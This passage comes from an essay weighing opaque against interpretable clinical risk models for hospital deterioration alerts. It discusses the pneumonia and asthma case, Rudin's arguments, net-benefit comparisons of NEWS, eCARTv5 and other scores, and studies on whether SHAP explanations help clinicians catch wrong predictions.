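where each f_j is a curve showing how much one item, such as age, adds to the risk, and each f_jk does the same for a pair of items. The whole model consists of 56 graphs. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, and a doctor could delete it or redraw it without retraining the rest. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risk, which the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, that these patients got earlier or more aggressive care.

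Reading the graphs also exposed a fault in the data. The records gave a heart rate of zero for 91% of the patients, apparently because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. The model therefore had no recorded heart rates between 40 and 120 to learn from.

Readable models have limits too. A graph can lead a reader to suspect a problem, but someone still has to find out how hospitals treated those patients. When Caruana and colleagues used the method to predict hospital readmissions, the model had more than 4,000 terms, so they showed only the six largest for each of three patients.

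Defenders of opaque models can fairly reply that the danger in the pneumonia case came from how the model would be used, and that someone could have foreseen it without reading any formula. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, accepts that the unrepaired model is correct for an insurer, who can use a forecast of deaths under the care patients usually get. The mistake would be to use that forecast to decide who goes without the care. To foresee this, someone could have asked how hospitals treated each group, or entered the same patient into the neural network with and without asthma and compared the results. But to make that comparison, they would have had to think of asthma first, and then of every other condition that might have the same problem.

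So the second premise holds for trials in which staff act on a model's output, but not for accuracy tests on old records. Even a trial would have revealed the asthma error only by sending asthma patients home. If they had made up a small share of the trial, good results among the other patients could have hidden the harm.

The same error can arise on a ward. Nurses may watch some patients so closely, perhaps after a risky operation, that they catch most problems early. A model trained on the records may then rate such patients as low risk. The patients keep the care that protected them if the hospital uses the score only to send extra help, but they lose it if the hospital uses low scores to check their vital signs less often.

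### Whether a transparent tool could do as well

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects the third premise. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she urges developers to build interpretable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful items, such as vital signs and blood tests, simple methods often perform about as well as complex ones.

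Rudin's reason is that building a model takes several rounds. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, switching between algorithms changed performance by 1% at most. The larger gains came from reading the results, finding errors in the data and retraining, which is easier with a model that people can follow. Results from the pneumonia records suggest something similar. The neural networks of the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 in AUROC on those records. The readable model of 2015 beat logistic regression by 0.014 and did slightly better than boosted trees.

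This makes the third premise hard to establish. A hospital can compare an opaque score with the transparent ones it knows about, but a better transparent score may be missing only because nobody has tried to build one. Rudin admits that building one takes computing time and expertise that many organisations lack, and that companies have little to gain from selling a model anyone could copy. She proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder proposal of hers would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The milder rule seems easy to defend, since developers already need that evidence for their own argument.

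Rudin's claim is weakest for free text and images, although Rudin thinks some interpretability is possible even there. Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2026), in *When is it safe to introduce an AI system into healthcare?*, note that interpretable alternatives may be impossible for large language models. A tool that uses such a model to read nursing notes may therefore have no transparent alternative. For scores built on vital signs and laboratory results, only direct comparisons can show how much accuracy an opaque model adds.

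Hatherley and colleagues argue that even if an opaque tool is more accurate, a transparent one may do patients more good, because people tend to reject algorithms that they find opaque. Suppose an opaque score flags 70% of deteriorating patients and nurses act on half of those flags, while a transparent score flags 63% and nurses act on 60%. Nurses would then act for 35% of deteriorating patients with the opaque score and about 38% with the transparent one. Véliz and colleagues worry about the opposite tendency, that staff will trust an algorithm too much, and wonder whether transparency might offer some protection. Nobody can tell without testing which tendency will be stronger on a given ward, so a fair comparison has to include how nurses respond to each score.

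### Risks that are hard to see

According to the fourth premise, hospitals can control the remaining risks. Véliz and colleagues argue that this is harder with models than with drugs, because aspirin works the same way from one decade to the next, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Even a fixed model can become inaccurate when its setting changes. They imagine a model that has learned to predict serious cancer in patients who live in a postcode with a toxic factory. After the factory closes, the model continues to predict severe disease there, and some patients have surgery they don't need.

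Drugs can have this problem too. Penicillin works as it always did, but many bacteria have become resistant to it, so doctors track resistance and change what they prescribe. Similarly, a hospital can keep using one version of a model and monitor its performance. The harder problem in the factory example is that unnecessary treatment looks like success. If a nurse responds to an alert, the doctor gives fluids and the patient stays well, the record looks the same whether the treatment prevented a collapse or the alert was false. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment.

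Proof that a score helps on average also doesn't show a nurse when the score is wrong. Suppose a trial found that a score saved three lives in every 1,000 patients but led to one death, because staff watched a patient with a low score less closely. The hospital would be right to use the score rather than have none. But a nurse looking at a low score couldn't tell from the trial whether it was wrong for that patient.

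Rudin thinks that opacity makes this worse, because users can't tell how to combine the score with what they know from elsewhere. Her example is COMPAS, a secret score that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The score ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Suppose a patient on a ward has a NEWS2 score of 6 and a pulse of 95, and has just walked back from the toilet. The nurse can see that the pulse added one point, so the score at rest might be 5. With an opaque score, the nurse couldn't tell how much the walk had affected it.

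This nurse can simply let the patient rest, take the pulse again and enter the new value. Retaking the pulse will not help with information the model never receives, such as a daughter's remark that her father is not himself. Durán and Jongsma suggest that a measure of the model's uncertainty could be one more sign of reliability. They also think doctors should understand the input data well enough to judge whether an output is reasonable. The same skills would help nurses. Transparency would not remove the problem either, since even a fully explained NEWS2 score can be a false alarm.

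How far the fourth premise holds depends on how the model's output is used. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation. When a score only prompts a nurse to visit a patient, the nurse can catch a false alarm during the visit. This doesn't help patients whom the model fails to flag, so the hospital has to keep up its usual checks on them.

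### A nurse's unexplained worry

Hospitals already let staff act on judgements nobody can fully explain. A nurse may call the rapid response team because a patient "doesn't look right". Wynn lists this kind of intuition among the arguments for opaque tools. If a hospital accepts that feeling as a reason to call for help, it seems inconsistent to reject a model's score because nobody can explain it.

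A model's risk score may be better tested than a nurse's judgement. Healthcare Purchasing News' *The fifth vital sign?* (2019) describes nurses' worry as the most common reason for calling a rapid response team, and says that nobody had evaluated how accurately it predicted deterioration. Hospitals had long been acting on worry when Mayo Clinic researchers set out to test it by asking nurses on four wards to rate their worry on a five-point scale at the start of each shift and whenever it changed. A prediction model is far easier to test, because it gives the same output for the same data and researchers can run it on millions of old records.

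An experienced nurse's intuition resembles an opaque model in some ways. Experienced nurses have seen many patients get worse, and they recognise the pattern before they can put it into words. A model also links patterns in past cases to what happened next. Hatherley and colleagues quote philosophers who observe that people often misjudge their real motives and invent reasons afterwards, so a doctor who asks a nurse "Why are you worried?" may not learn the true cause.

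A nurse's explanation for a worry can be useful even if something else first caused the worry. If the nurse says that the patient was chatting yesterday and is silent today, the doctor learns a fact that anyone can check. The nurse can also check the patient again, feel whether the skin is clammy, or ask the family if the silence is normal. Each step may confirm the worry or end it. An early warning model can only recalculate from what staff have entered in the record.

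A model's errors can also reach more patients than a nurse's. A nurse who underestimates pain in older men affects the patients on one ward, and a colleague on the next shift may notice. A model with a similar fault repeats it at every hospital that uses it. But the developer can correct the model everywhere at once, which nobody can do with a habit shared by thousands of nurses.

A nurse's judgement and the CONCERN score are not always independent. A high score may largely reflect the nurse's worry, so a doctor who hears about both may be counting the same evidence twice.

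Hospitals treat a nurse's worry as a reason to examine a patient sooner, and the comparison supports using a high score from an opaque model in the same way. It does not support using a low score as a reason not to examine the patient. An unexplained low score does not justify ignoring a worried nurse, just as a nurse's unexplained calm would not justify ignoring a patient with a NEWS2 score of 7.

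## How much accuracy opaque models add to simple scores

The claim that no transparent tool performs as well as an opaque model needs numerical evidence. Developers usually report the difference in AUROC between their model and a points score, but AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds. Net benefit measures how useful a score is at the threshold where staff act on it.

### Net benefit

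Net benefit is correct flags minus false flags, with false flags weighted by the harm they do relative to a missed case. For n patients,

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

where TP is the number of correct flags (true positives), FP is the number of false flags (false positives), and p is the lowest risk at which staff would act. The weight follows from p. A nurse who would check a patient at a risk of 5%, but no lower, accepts 19 wasted visits for each visit to a patient who is deteriorating. Each wasted visit therefore counts as 1/19 of a correct flag, which is 0.05/0.95.

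If a simple score flags 600 of 10,000 patients, 60 correctly and 540 falsely, and each false flag counts 1/19 as much as a correct one, the score's net benefit is 60 − 540/19, or 31.6 per 10,000. An opaque model that flags 62 patients correctly and 540 falsely has a net benefit of 33.6, a gain of 2. A model that correctly flagged the same 60 patients as the simple score, with 38 fewer false flags, would gain just as much.

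The result depends on p, the lowest risk at which nurses would act. If a ward were so short of nurses that they would act only at a risk of 10% or more, each false flag would cancel out 1/9 of a correct one. The 540 false flags would then cancel out all 60 correct ones, and the simple score would be no better than no score.

Net benefit is still calculated from which patients a model flags, not from how many recover. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) makes this objection to the usual performance measures.

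### Two million hospital stays in Denmark

Researchers in Denmark used net benefit to compare simple and complex scores in 15 hospitals, with records from 2018 to 2023. They released the study as a preprint in 2025, *Complex models, marginal benefits*, and published it in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. They tested four ways of predicting death within 24 hours, with these results in the preprint:

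| Score | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS-Light | NEWS without blood pressure and temperature | 0.879 |
| NEWS | The full points score | 0.902 |
| DEWS | NEWS-Light plus age and sex | 0.908 |
| XGB-EWS | Vital signs, demographics, blood tests and medical history | 0.932 |

XGB-EWS is opaque by any standard because it consists of boosted trees, and some of its inputs are lists of numbers that a language model produced from the patient's medical history.

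The researchers also tried to correct for the effects of treatment, which caused errors in the pneumonia models and can make a correct flag look false. They used propensity score weighting, which estimates from the records how likely each patient was to be treated, then reweights the patients so that treatment distorts the comparison less. This method can't correct for anything staff did but didn't record.

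*AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the journal version, which covers 2,080,765 hospital stays. At the most favourable threshold, XGB-EWS correctly identified 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients than NEWS did. That is about 395 deaths across the whole study, or roughly five per hospital per year. The figure in the preprint was 1.8. According to the preprint, only some correct identifications lead to a life saved.

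The complex model's gain varied widely around this average. It was 0.9 per 10,000 among patients with a NEWS of 0 to 4 and 78.1 per 10,000 among those with a NEWS of 7 or more. Many more of the high-scoring patients die, so there are more deaths for a better model to predict. NEWS also does little to distinguish between very sick patients, whereas blood tests and medical history can help tell them apart.

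Yesil concludes that hospitals should reserve complex models for patients who are already unstable. But NEWS has already flagged those patients for an emergency response, so another alert would be redundant, though the model could help staff decide whom to see first or who most needs the last intensive care bed. The patients NEWS overlooks are in the low-scoring group, where the complex model found fewer than one extra death per 10,000.

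The Danish results also suggest that a simpler score could be enough for some patients. In the low-scoring group, the loss from leaving out blood pressure and temperature was 0.1 per 10,000. According to *Complex models, marginal benefits*, the shorter score would save about 3 minutes per patient encounter and free the equivalent of 98.1 full-time posts a year for direct care. These two figures are consistent only if an "encounter" means one round of vital signs, not a whole hospital stay.

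However, a nurse must take every measurement in NEWS to know that a patient scores below 5. A patient with a systolic pressure of 85 and otherwise normal readings would score 3 on the full chart and 0 on the short one, and a 3 is enough to bring a review. In the high-scoring group, the short score lost 60.2 per 10,000. A ward could perhaps use the short score between full sets of measurements, for patients whose last full score was low, but someone would have to test that. The preprint calls for a randomised trial of NEWS-Light against NEWS.

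### A larger gap in Connecticut

The Danish study counted only deaths within 24 hours, so a patient who went to intensive care and survived was a non-event, although early warning scores are largely meant to find such patients. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* counted moves from ward to intensive care as well as deaths on the ward. It compared six scores on the same 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system from 2019 to 2023. Three of the scores are proprietary: eCARTv5, the Epic Deterioration Index, and the Rothman Index, another commercial score that uses patients' records.

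To compare the scores fairly, the researchers set each threshold to match the sensitivity of a NEWS of 5, which caught about half of the deteriorations in the following 24 hours. The table applies the study's published rates to 10,000 observations, with net benefit calculated at p = 5%. The Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), an older points score, caught slightly fewer patients than the others at its nearest available threshold.

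| Score and threshold | AUROC | Correct flags | False flags | Net benefit per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5, 94 | 0.895 | 57 | 273 | 43 |
| NEWS, 5 | 0.829 | 57 | 543 | 28 |
| MEWS, 3 | 0.757 | 48 | 542 | 20 |
| Rothman Index, 41 | 0.828 | 57 | 763 | 16 |
| Epic Deterioration Index, 41 | 0.808 | 56 | 834 | 12 |

Here eCARTv5 gains about 14 per 10,000 over NEWS, several times the Danish figure, all of it from halving the false flags. The other two proprietary scores do worse than NEWS. A hospital that replaced NEWS with the Epic index at these thresholds would get about 290 more false flags per 10,000 observations, from a model whose workings are secret. The Rothman Index has almost the same AUROC as NEWS but produces 220 more false flags, which is a good reason not to choose a score by its AUROC.

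Over a whole hospital stay, a NEWS of 5 would have triggered an alert for 32% of patients and eCARTv5 for 20%, or 41,540 fewer patients. But eCARTv5 would have missed 66 more deteriorations out of 16,693, and its alerts came a median of 22 hours before the event instead of 31. At a higher threshold, matched to a NEWS of 7, eCARTv5 found 1,473 more deteriorations than NEWS, alerted on 4,809 fewer patients and gave 11 hours of warning, compared with 8 for NEWS and 1 for the Epic index.

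Two of the researchers hold a patent on eCART and receive royalties from it, and one of them also owns equity in the company AgileMD. These interests are a reason to want the result replicated by researchers with no financial stake in the score. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* reports a similar gap, 0.834 for eCARTv5 against 0.766 for NEWS, but the score's own developers conducted that study.

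The comparison may also be unfair to the Epic and Rothman scores, because staff could see them during the study, while the researchers calculated eCARTv5 and NEWS afterwards. If a nurse acted on a high Epic score and prevented a collapse, the researchers counted that score as a false alarm. The ranking was much the same whether or not hospitals sent the alerts to nurses' phones, so staff responses to the scores probably explain little of the gap. Still, the Epic index appeared to outperform NEWS in two earlier studies, at Michigan and Vanderbilt. The Vanderbilt researchers counted rapid response calls as deterioration, which would favour the index if staff made those calls because of high Epic scores.

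An alert can be useful even if the model behind it is weak at ranking patients by risk. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes a hospital programme in which the Epic index alerted the rapid response team automatically and deaths were lower.

The complex model probably gained so much more in Connecticut than in Denmark in large part because the outcomes were different. Patients within a day of death tend to have very abnormal vital signs, which NEWS detects well; its AUROC was 0.90 in Denmark and 0.83 in Connecticut. A move to intensive care also depends partly on a decision by staff, so a model that uses what nurses chart may be predicting a transfer that the nurse and doctor are already discussing. The Yale researchers acknowledge that they don't know how many of the deteriorations the scores found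 were ones the clinicians didn't already know about.

### More information or a more complex formula

Comparing eCARTv5 with NEWS doesn't separate the effect of the model's more complex formula from the effect of having far more information. The Yale researchers think both contribute. Boosted trees handle interactions and missing values well, but eCARTv5 also has dozens of inputs that NEWS lacks, many of them trends. Two of its most heavily weighted inputs are the highest respiratory rate and the lowest systolic pressure of the past 24 hours, and none of the other scores uses either. Trends help avoid false alarms about patients whose readings are always abnormal, such as people with atrial fibrillation (a persistent irregular heartbeat) or kidney failure.

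Using any of that information doesn't require an opaque formula. A nurse can read yesterday's highest respiratory rate off the chart, and a committee could assign points to it. In the Danish study, adding the patient's age and sex to NEWS-Light raised its AUROC from 0.879 to 0.908. That closed more than half of the gap to the boosted trees and put NEWS-Light slightly ahead of full NEWS, without requiring a blood pressure measurement.

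To find out what opacity itself adds, researchers have to give a readable model and an opaque one the same patients and the same inputs. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* did this in 2026 with records of 387,407 emergency visits, predicting which patients the hospital would admit. The readable model was an explainable boosting machine, the same kind of curve-based model that Caruana's group built for pneumonia. Two hours after arrival the results were:

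| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.7420 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.8168 |
| Opaque boosted trees | 0.8208 |

Logistic regression did much worse because it has to model each input's effect as a straight line, which can't show that temperatures of 35°C and 40°C are both bad signs. Replacing the lines with curves and adding terms for pairs of inputs closed 95% of the gap with the opaque model. The remaining gap of 0.004 is probably not due to chance, but it amounts to 4 more correctly ranked pairs in every 1,000.

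*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found an even smaller difference in survey data about heart disease. An explainable boosting machine had an AUROC of 0.8430, and the best opaque model, a large pretrained network, had 0.8440. The network took 19 minutes to score 88,413 people, while the boosting machine took a tenth of a second. This is only weak evidence about early warning scores, because the respondents were not hospital patients and a questionnaire doesn't record hour-to-hour changes as a ward chart does.

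*An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) tested a task closer to nursing and found that boosted trees, an opaque model, ranked patients by fall risk better than a readable score did. However, the importance of each input changed more in the trees than in the score when the researchers moved the cut-offs that defined who was at risk. A hospital that later revised its definition of high risk might end up with a rather different model.

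These results mostly support Rudin's view that readable models can be nearly as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful items. They also show that readable models vary widely in accuracy, so comparing an opaque model only with logistic regression or a points score from 2012 will overstate how much accuracy opacity adds.

Opaque models may add more accuracy when they can use free text. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) describes a neural network that uses intensive care patients' clinical notes and their measurements over time. Its AUROC was 0.786, compared with 0.749 for boosted trees and 0.717 for logistic regression. Some of the advantage may come from what doctors and nurses wrote rather than from the network itself.

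### Adding the nurse's concern

Hospitals can also use nurses' concern without reading their notes, by counting how often they chart. CONCERN does this with boosted trees. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether the same idea works in a plain logistic regression and how much it adds to vital signs.

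The study used records of 63,285 intensive care stays from a database covering 208 American hospitals. In 5.4% of the stays, the patient died or had a cardiac arrest. For each patient, the researchers took a 24-hour window that ended 12 hours before the event, or 12 hours before discharge if there was none. They counted the nurses' observations in that window and took the MEWS points for its last hour. Patients who went on to deteriorate had more of almost every type of observation. For example, they averaged 35 blood pressure readings, compared with 22 for the others. Only the number of notes was about the same.

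The main measure was the F-measure, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) in one number and is low if either is low:

F = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

| Model | PPV | Sensitivity | F-measure | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEWS alone | 12% | 24% | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Charting frequency alone | 19% | 23% | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 26% | 28% | 0.25 | 0.71 |

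MEWS alone produced about seven false flags for each correct one, while the combined model produced fewer than three. At p = 5%, that is a gain in net benefit of roughly 24 per 10,000 patients. Charting frequency did as well as the vital-signs score in AUROC, although it includes only how often staff took vital signs, not the readings.

Wan and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method, k-Shape, which groups patients by the shape of their readings over time. They hoped that a pattern such as a sharp rise followed by a slow decline would help predict deterioration whatever time of day it occurred. The F-measure dropped to 0.06, and the flagged patients were hardly more likely to deteriorate than anyone else. Similarly, the CONCERN team tried several algorithms on charting data in earlier work and found logistic regression the most effective.

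The gain from adding nurses' concern is likely to be smaller on a ward. The combined model was compared only with MEWS, which ranked patients worst of the six scores in Connecticut. The combined model also learned new weights for the MEWS points while MEWS kept its fixed ones, so some of the improvement may come from the reweighting rather than from nurses' concern. The choice of window also made the task easier than it is in practice. A nurse on shift has to tell a deteriorating patient from one who is three days from going home, but the comparison patients were 12 to 36 hours from discharge, when they were presumably at their best and nurses had little reason to check them often.

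Even so, the information that makes CONCERN unusual seems to work in a formula that fits on one page. A hospital could publish the coefficients, and a doctor could see that a patient's score rose because nurses had checked their blood pressure 12 more times than usual.

### Which gains could justify opacity

A hospital that has NEWS and can buy eCARTv5 is choosing between existing scores. If the Connecticut figures hold on its own wards, eCARTv5 would find as many deteriorating patients as NEWS with half the false alarms. That gain is large enough to justify using an opaque score on general wards, at least for sending extra help. A gain as small as the Danish figure would not justify it. The hospital can find out which gain to expect by running both scores on its own records and counting intensive care transfers and deaths separately.

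This justification might not hold up if an explainable boosting machine were given all of eCARTv5's inputs, which none of these studies did. If it lost only 0.004 in AUROC, as it did in the emergency department, it would keep about 94% of eCARTv5's lead over NEWS, leaving only the other 6% to justify the opaque formula. Under Rudin's milder rule, the developer of an opaque score would have to report that comparison.

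The Danish gain is large for patients with a NEWS of 7 or more, but using it is awkward. These patients all qualify for urgent help already, so ranking them mainly determines who waits. The hospital owes an explanation to anyone it refuses a bed, and an opaque score can't provide one. A doctor could use the score to choose whom to examine first, then decide who gets a bed based on the examinations.

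Opaque models are easiest to justify for reading written notes, where there may be no interpretable alternative. So far, the evidence that using notes this way improves accuracy comes from intensive care, where staff already watch every patient closely. Ward nurses look after more patients and see each one less often, so they are more likely to miss a remark in the previous night's notes, and a model that caught it would be more useful there.

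## What explanations added to an opaque model can do

A hospital can try to make an opaque score easier to understand by adding post hoc explanations. After the model makes a prediction, a second method produces an account of it, without changing the model.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is probably the most widely used explanation method. It compares a patient's predicted risk with the average prediction and divides the difference among the inputs. It uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a team's winnings among players who had contributed unequally.

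Take an invented patient and a model with only three inputs:

| Step | Risk |
|---|---|
| Average prediction | 3% |
| Respiratory rate of 28 a minute | +4 points |
| Frequent charting by nurses | +3 points |
| Age 81 | +2 points |
| **This patient's prediction** | **12%** |

The software arrives at these numbers by giving the model the patient's values one at a time. Until it supplies a value, it fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the predictions. How much an input adds can depend on when its turn comes. Suppose that fast breathing alone raises the predicted risk from 3% to 6%, frequent charting alone raises it to 5%, and the two together raise it to 10%. Breathing then adds 3 points if it comes before charting and 5 points if it comes after. Each happens in half of the six possible orders, so breathing contributes 4 points on average. Charting adds 2 or 4 points,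 which averages 3, and age adds 2 in any order. In symbols,

φ_i = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where φ_i is the contribution of input i, S is the set of inputs that came before it, and v(S) is the average prediction when the model has only those. The contributions always add up to the gap between the patient's prediction and the average, which here is 9 points.

Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so for real models the software uses faster methods that avoid trying every order. With boosted trees, it often divides the running score among the inputs rather than the probability, and in that case the numbers it shows are not percentage points of risk.

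### What a nurse can learn from the numbers

The nurse now knows which reading to check first. If a recount shows that the patient is breathing normally, the predicted risk will fall to about 7%, rather than the 8% implied by the table, because fast breathing had also made the frequent charting count for more, and that extra effect disappears. A different model that just added 4, 3 and 2 points would produce the same table, but its prediction would fall to 8%. So the nurse can't work out from the table how a corrected reading will change the predicted risk, even though the table's numbers add up exactly.

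Each input's contribution also depends on which patients the software uses for comparison. If it compared the same patient, at 12%, with a ward where the average prediction is 8%, it would have only 4 percentage points to divide among the three inputs. Age might then contribute nothing if most patients on that ward were as old.

The table doesn't show what is causing the fast breathing, which could be pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung or pain. It also doesn't show which treatment would help. A sedative might slow the breathing and lower the score while making the patient worse.

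The nurse also cannot tell from the table whether 12% is right, because the contributions would still add up to 12% if the patient's real risk were 2%. In an Italian experiment, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) used a model that predicted whether each of 50 patients with COVID-19 needed to be in hospital. They chose the patients so that half of the predictions were wrong. The SHAP explanations agreed with the model's prediction for all 50 patients, including the 25 for whom it was wrong.

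### The charge that explanations mislead

Two papers from 2021 argue that hospitals and regulators expect too much of explanations added to opaque models. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, say that current methods are unlikely to create trust, make a model transparent or reduce bias when a clinician is deciding about one patient. They recommend thorough testing instead, both on the developers' own patients and on patients from elsewhere, and caution against requiring explanations for clinical use.

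*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) explains how the harm could arise. The second method fits a simpler account to the model's outputs, so the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the prediction. Users get the false impression that they know how the model works, which the paper calls "ersatz understanding", and may become overconfident. A tiny change in the input can also lead to a very different explanation. An investigator who relies on the explanation after a mistake could end up further from the cause. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, adds that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

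Researchers who build models for intensive care patients with sepsis explain their models more often than they test them on patients from elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 75 studies of these models. Of those studies, 64 included some kind of explanation, 27 included a test on outside patients, and 3 included a prospective evaluation. Adding SHAP to a finished model takes a programmer little time, while a test at another hospital can take months.

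*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and colleagues rely on those reasons anyway. Scientists learn from idealised models that they know to be false. The paper also cites an experiment in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. Being able to predict such changes is a kind of understanding, and Babic and colleagues are too pessimistic if they mean to rule it out.

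The comparison with human experts is weaker, because a nurse who doubts a SHAP table can only check the readings in it and can't ask further questions, as a doctor can with a colleague.

Critics also argue that no explanation can be completely faithful. Rudin reasons that a perfect explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the model. This is a good argument about explanations of a whole model, but SHAP accounts exactly for a single prediction, without showing how to calculate the next. Whether that is enough depends on the user's purpose. Developers want to find faults in the model, nurses have to decide whether to trust an alert and what to do about it, and managers want staff to accept the tool.

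### Finding faults in a model

Post hoc explanations are most useful to the people who build and check models. They can run SHAP on thousands of past patients and plot each input's contribution against its value. The resulting curves somewhat resemble those of a readable model. If this method had existed in the 1990s, the pneumonia researchers might have found the asthma error by checking their neural network's inputs one by one.

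Babic and colleagues accept that researchers may find it helpful to form hypotheses from several different approximations of a model and then test them. Following a misleading explanation is less serious in this work, where it wastes an analyst's time, than in nursing, where it may leave a patient without help.

Analysts can miss faults too. If a model uses both the latest respiratory rate and the highest one of the day, SHAP may split the credit between them, so that neither looks important. Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which explanations failed to reveal that a model relied on accidental patterns in its data, and a study in which explanation methods gave results that looked reassuring for untrained models. Analysts can check for this second problem by running the explanation method on a copy of the model with random weights. If the results look as sensible as before, they should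 not rely on the method.

A model that looks fair during development can still treat groups of patients differently once a hospital uses it. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (2024), a review of arguments for and against requiring explainability, cites authors who think explanations may help developers avoid bias but also want regular audits in the clinic.

### Deciding whether to trust one alert

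An explanation helps a nurse judge an alert if it makes the nurse more likely to follow correct alerts and to overrule wrong ones. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, studied this in a randomized experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' test results and chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

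Each participant began with two cases without help. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the participants also saw explanations, which were heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that the model relied on. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. The explanations for biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

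Without a model, the participants' accuracy was 73.0%. It changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Explanations recovered only about 2 of those points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit is still possible. Clinicians who saw biased predictions with explanations were still less accurate than they had been without a model, by 4.9 points even at the favourable end of the estimate. Most of the lost accuracy came from diagnosing illnesses that the patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the team had expected participants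 to notice the obviously wrong heatmaps and stop relying on the model.

The result may not carry over fully to early warning scores. A heatmap shows where the model detected something but not what, while a bar labelled "respiratory rate" is easy to understand. The participants also could not examine patients because they were answering an online survey. A ward nurse can count the patient's breaths, which might make a bad prediction easier to spot.

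But an explanation that is easier to read can also make a wrong prediction more convincing. In the Italian study, ten doctors each saw five correct predictions followed by five wrong ones, with SHAP and two other kinds of explanation. They agreed with 86% of the predictions, so even if they agreed with all 50 correct ones, they also agreed with at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones.

Bergomi and colleagues see this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output against better evidence. The experiment can't show that the explanations caused this bias, because no group of doctors saw the predictions alone. The wrong predictions also seem to have been for harder cases, and they came after five correct ones, which may have built up the doctors' trust. Still, the doctors had three explanations for every patient and rarely used them to catch an error.

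Other experiments with medical images give mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw explanations. The second gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations made radiologists 4.7 points more accurate at finding lung lesions on X-rays. The radiologists followed the model more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong, which is what a nurse would want from explanations.

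One possible reason for the difference is that a radiologist can see whether the highlighted spot contains a lesion. Participants in the Jabbour study had to realise that the highlighted area was irrelevant to the diagnosis, which is harder. If this is right, an explanation will help a nurse most when it points to something the nurse can check at the bedside. Researchers could test this by giving some nurses a SHAP table and others a plain list of the patient's abnormal readings, with both groups seeing some false alerts.

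Tests of explanations must include wrong predictions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit, but the study used only cases in which the advice was correct. In such a test, anything that makes people more likely to agree with the model will look like an improvement.

### Choosing what to do

A doctor or nurse who accepts that a patient is at risk may use the explanation to decide where to start. If respiratory rate contributed most to the prediction, for example, it makes sense to listen to the chest and check the oxygen saturation.

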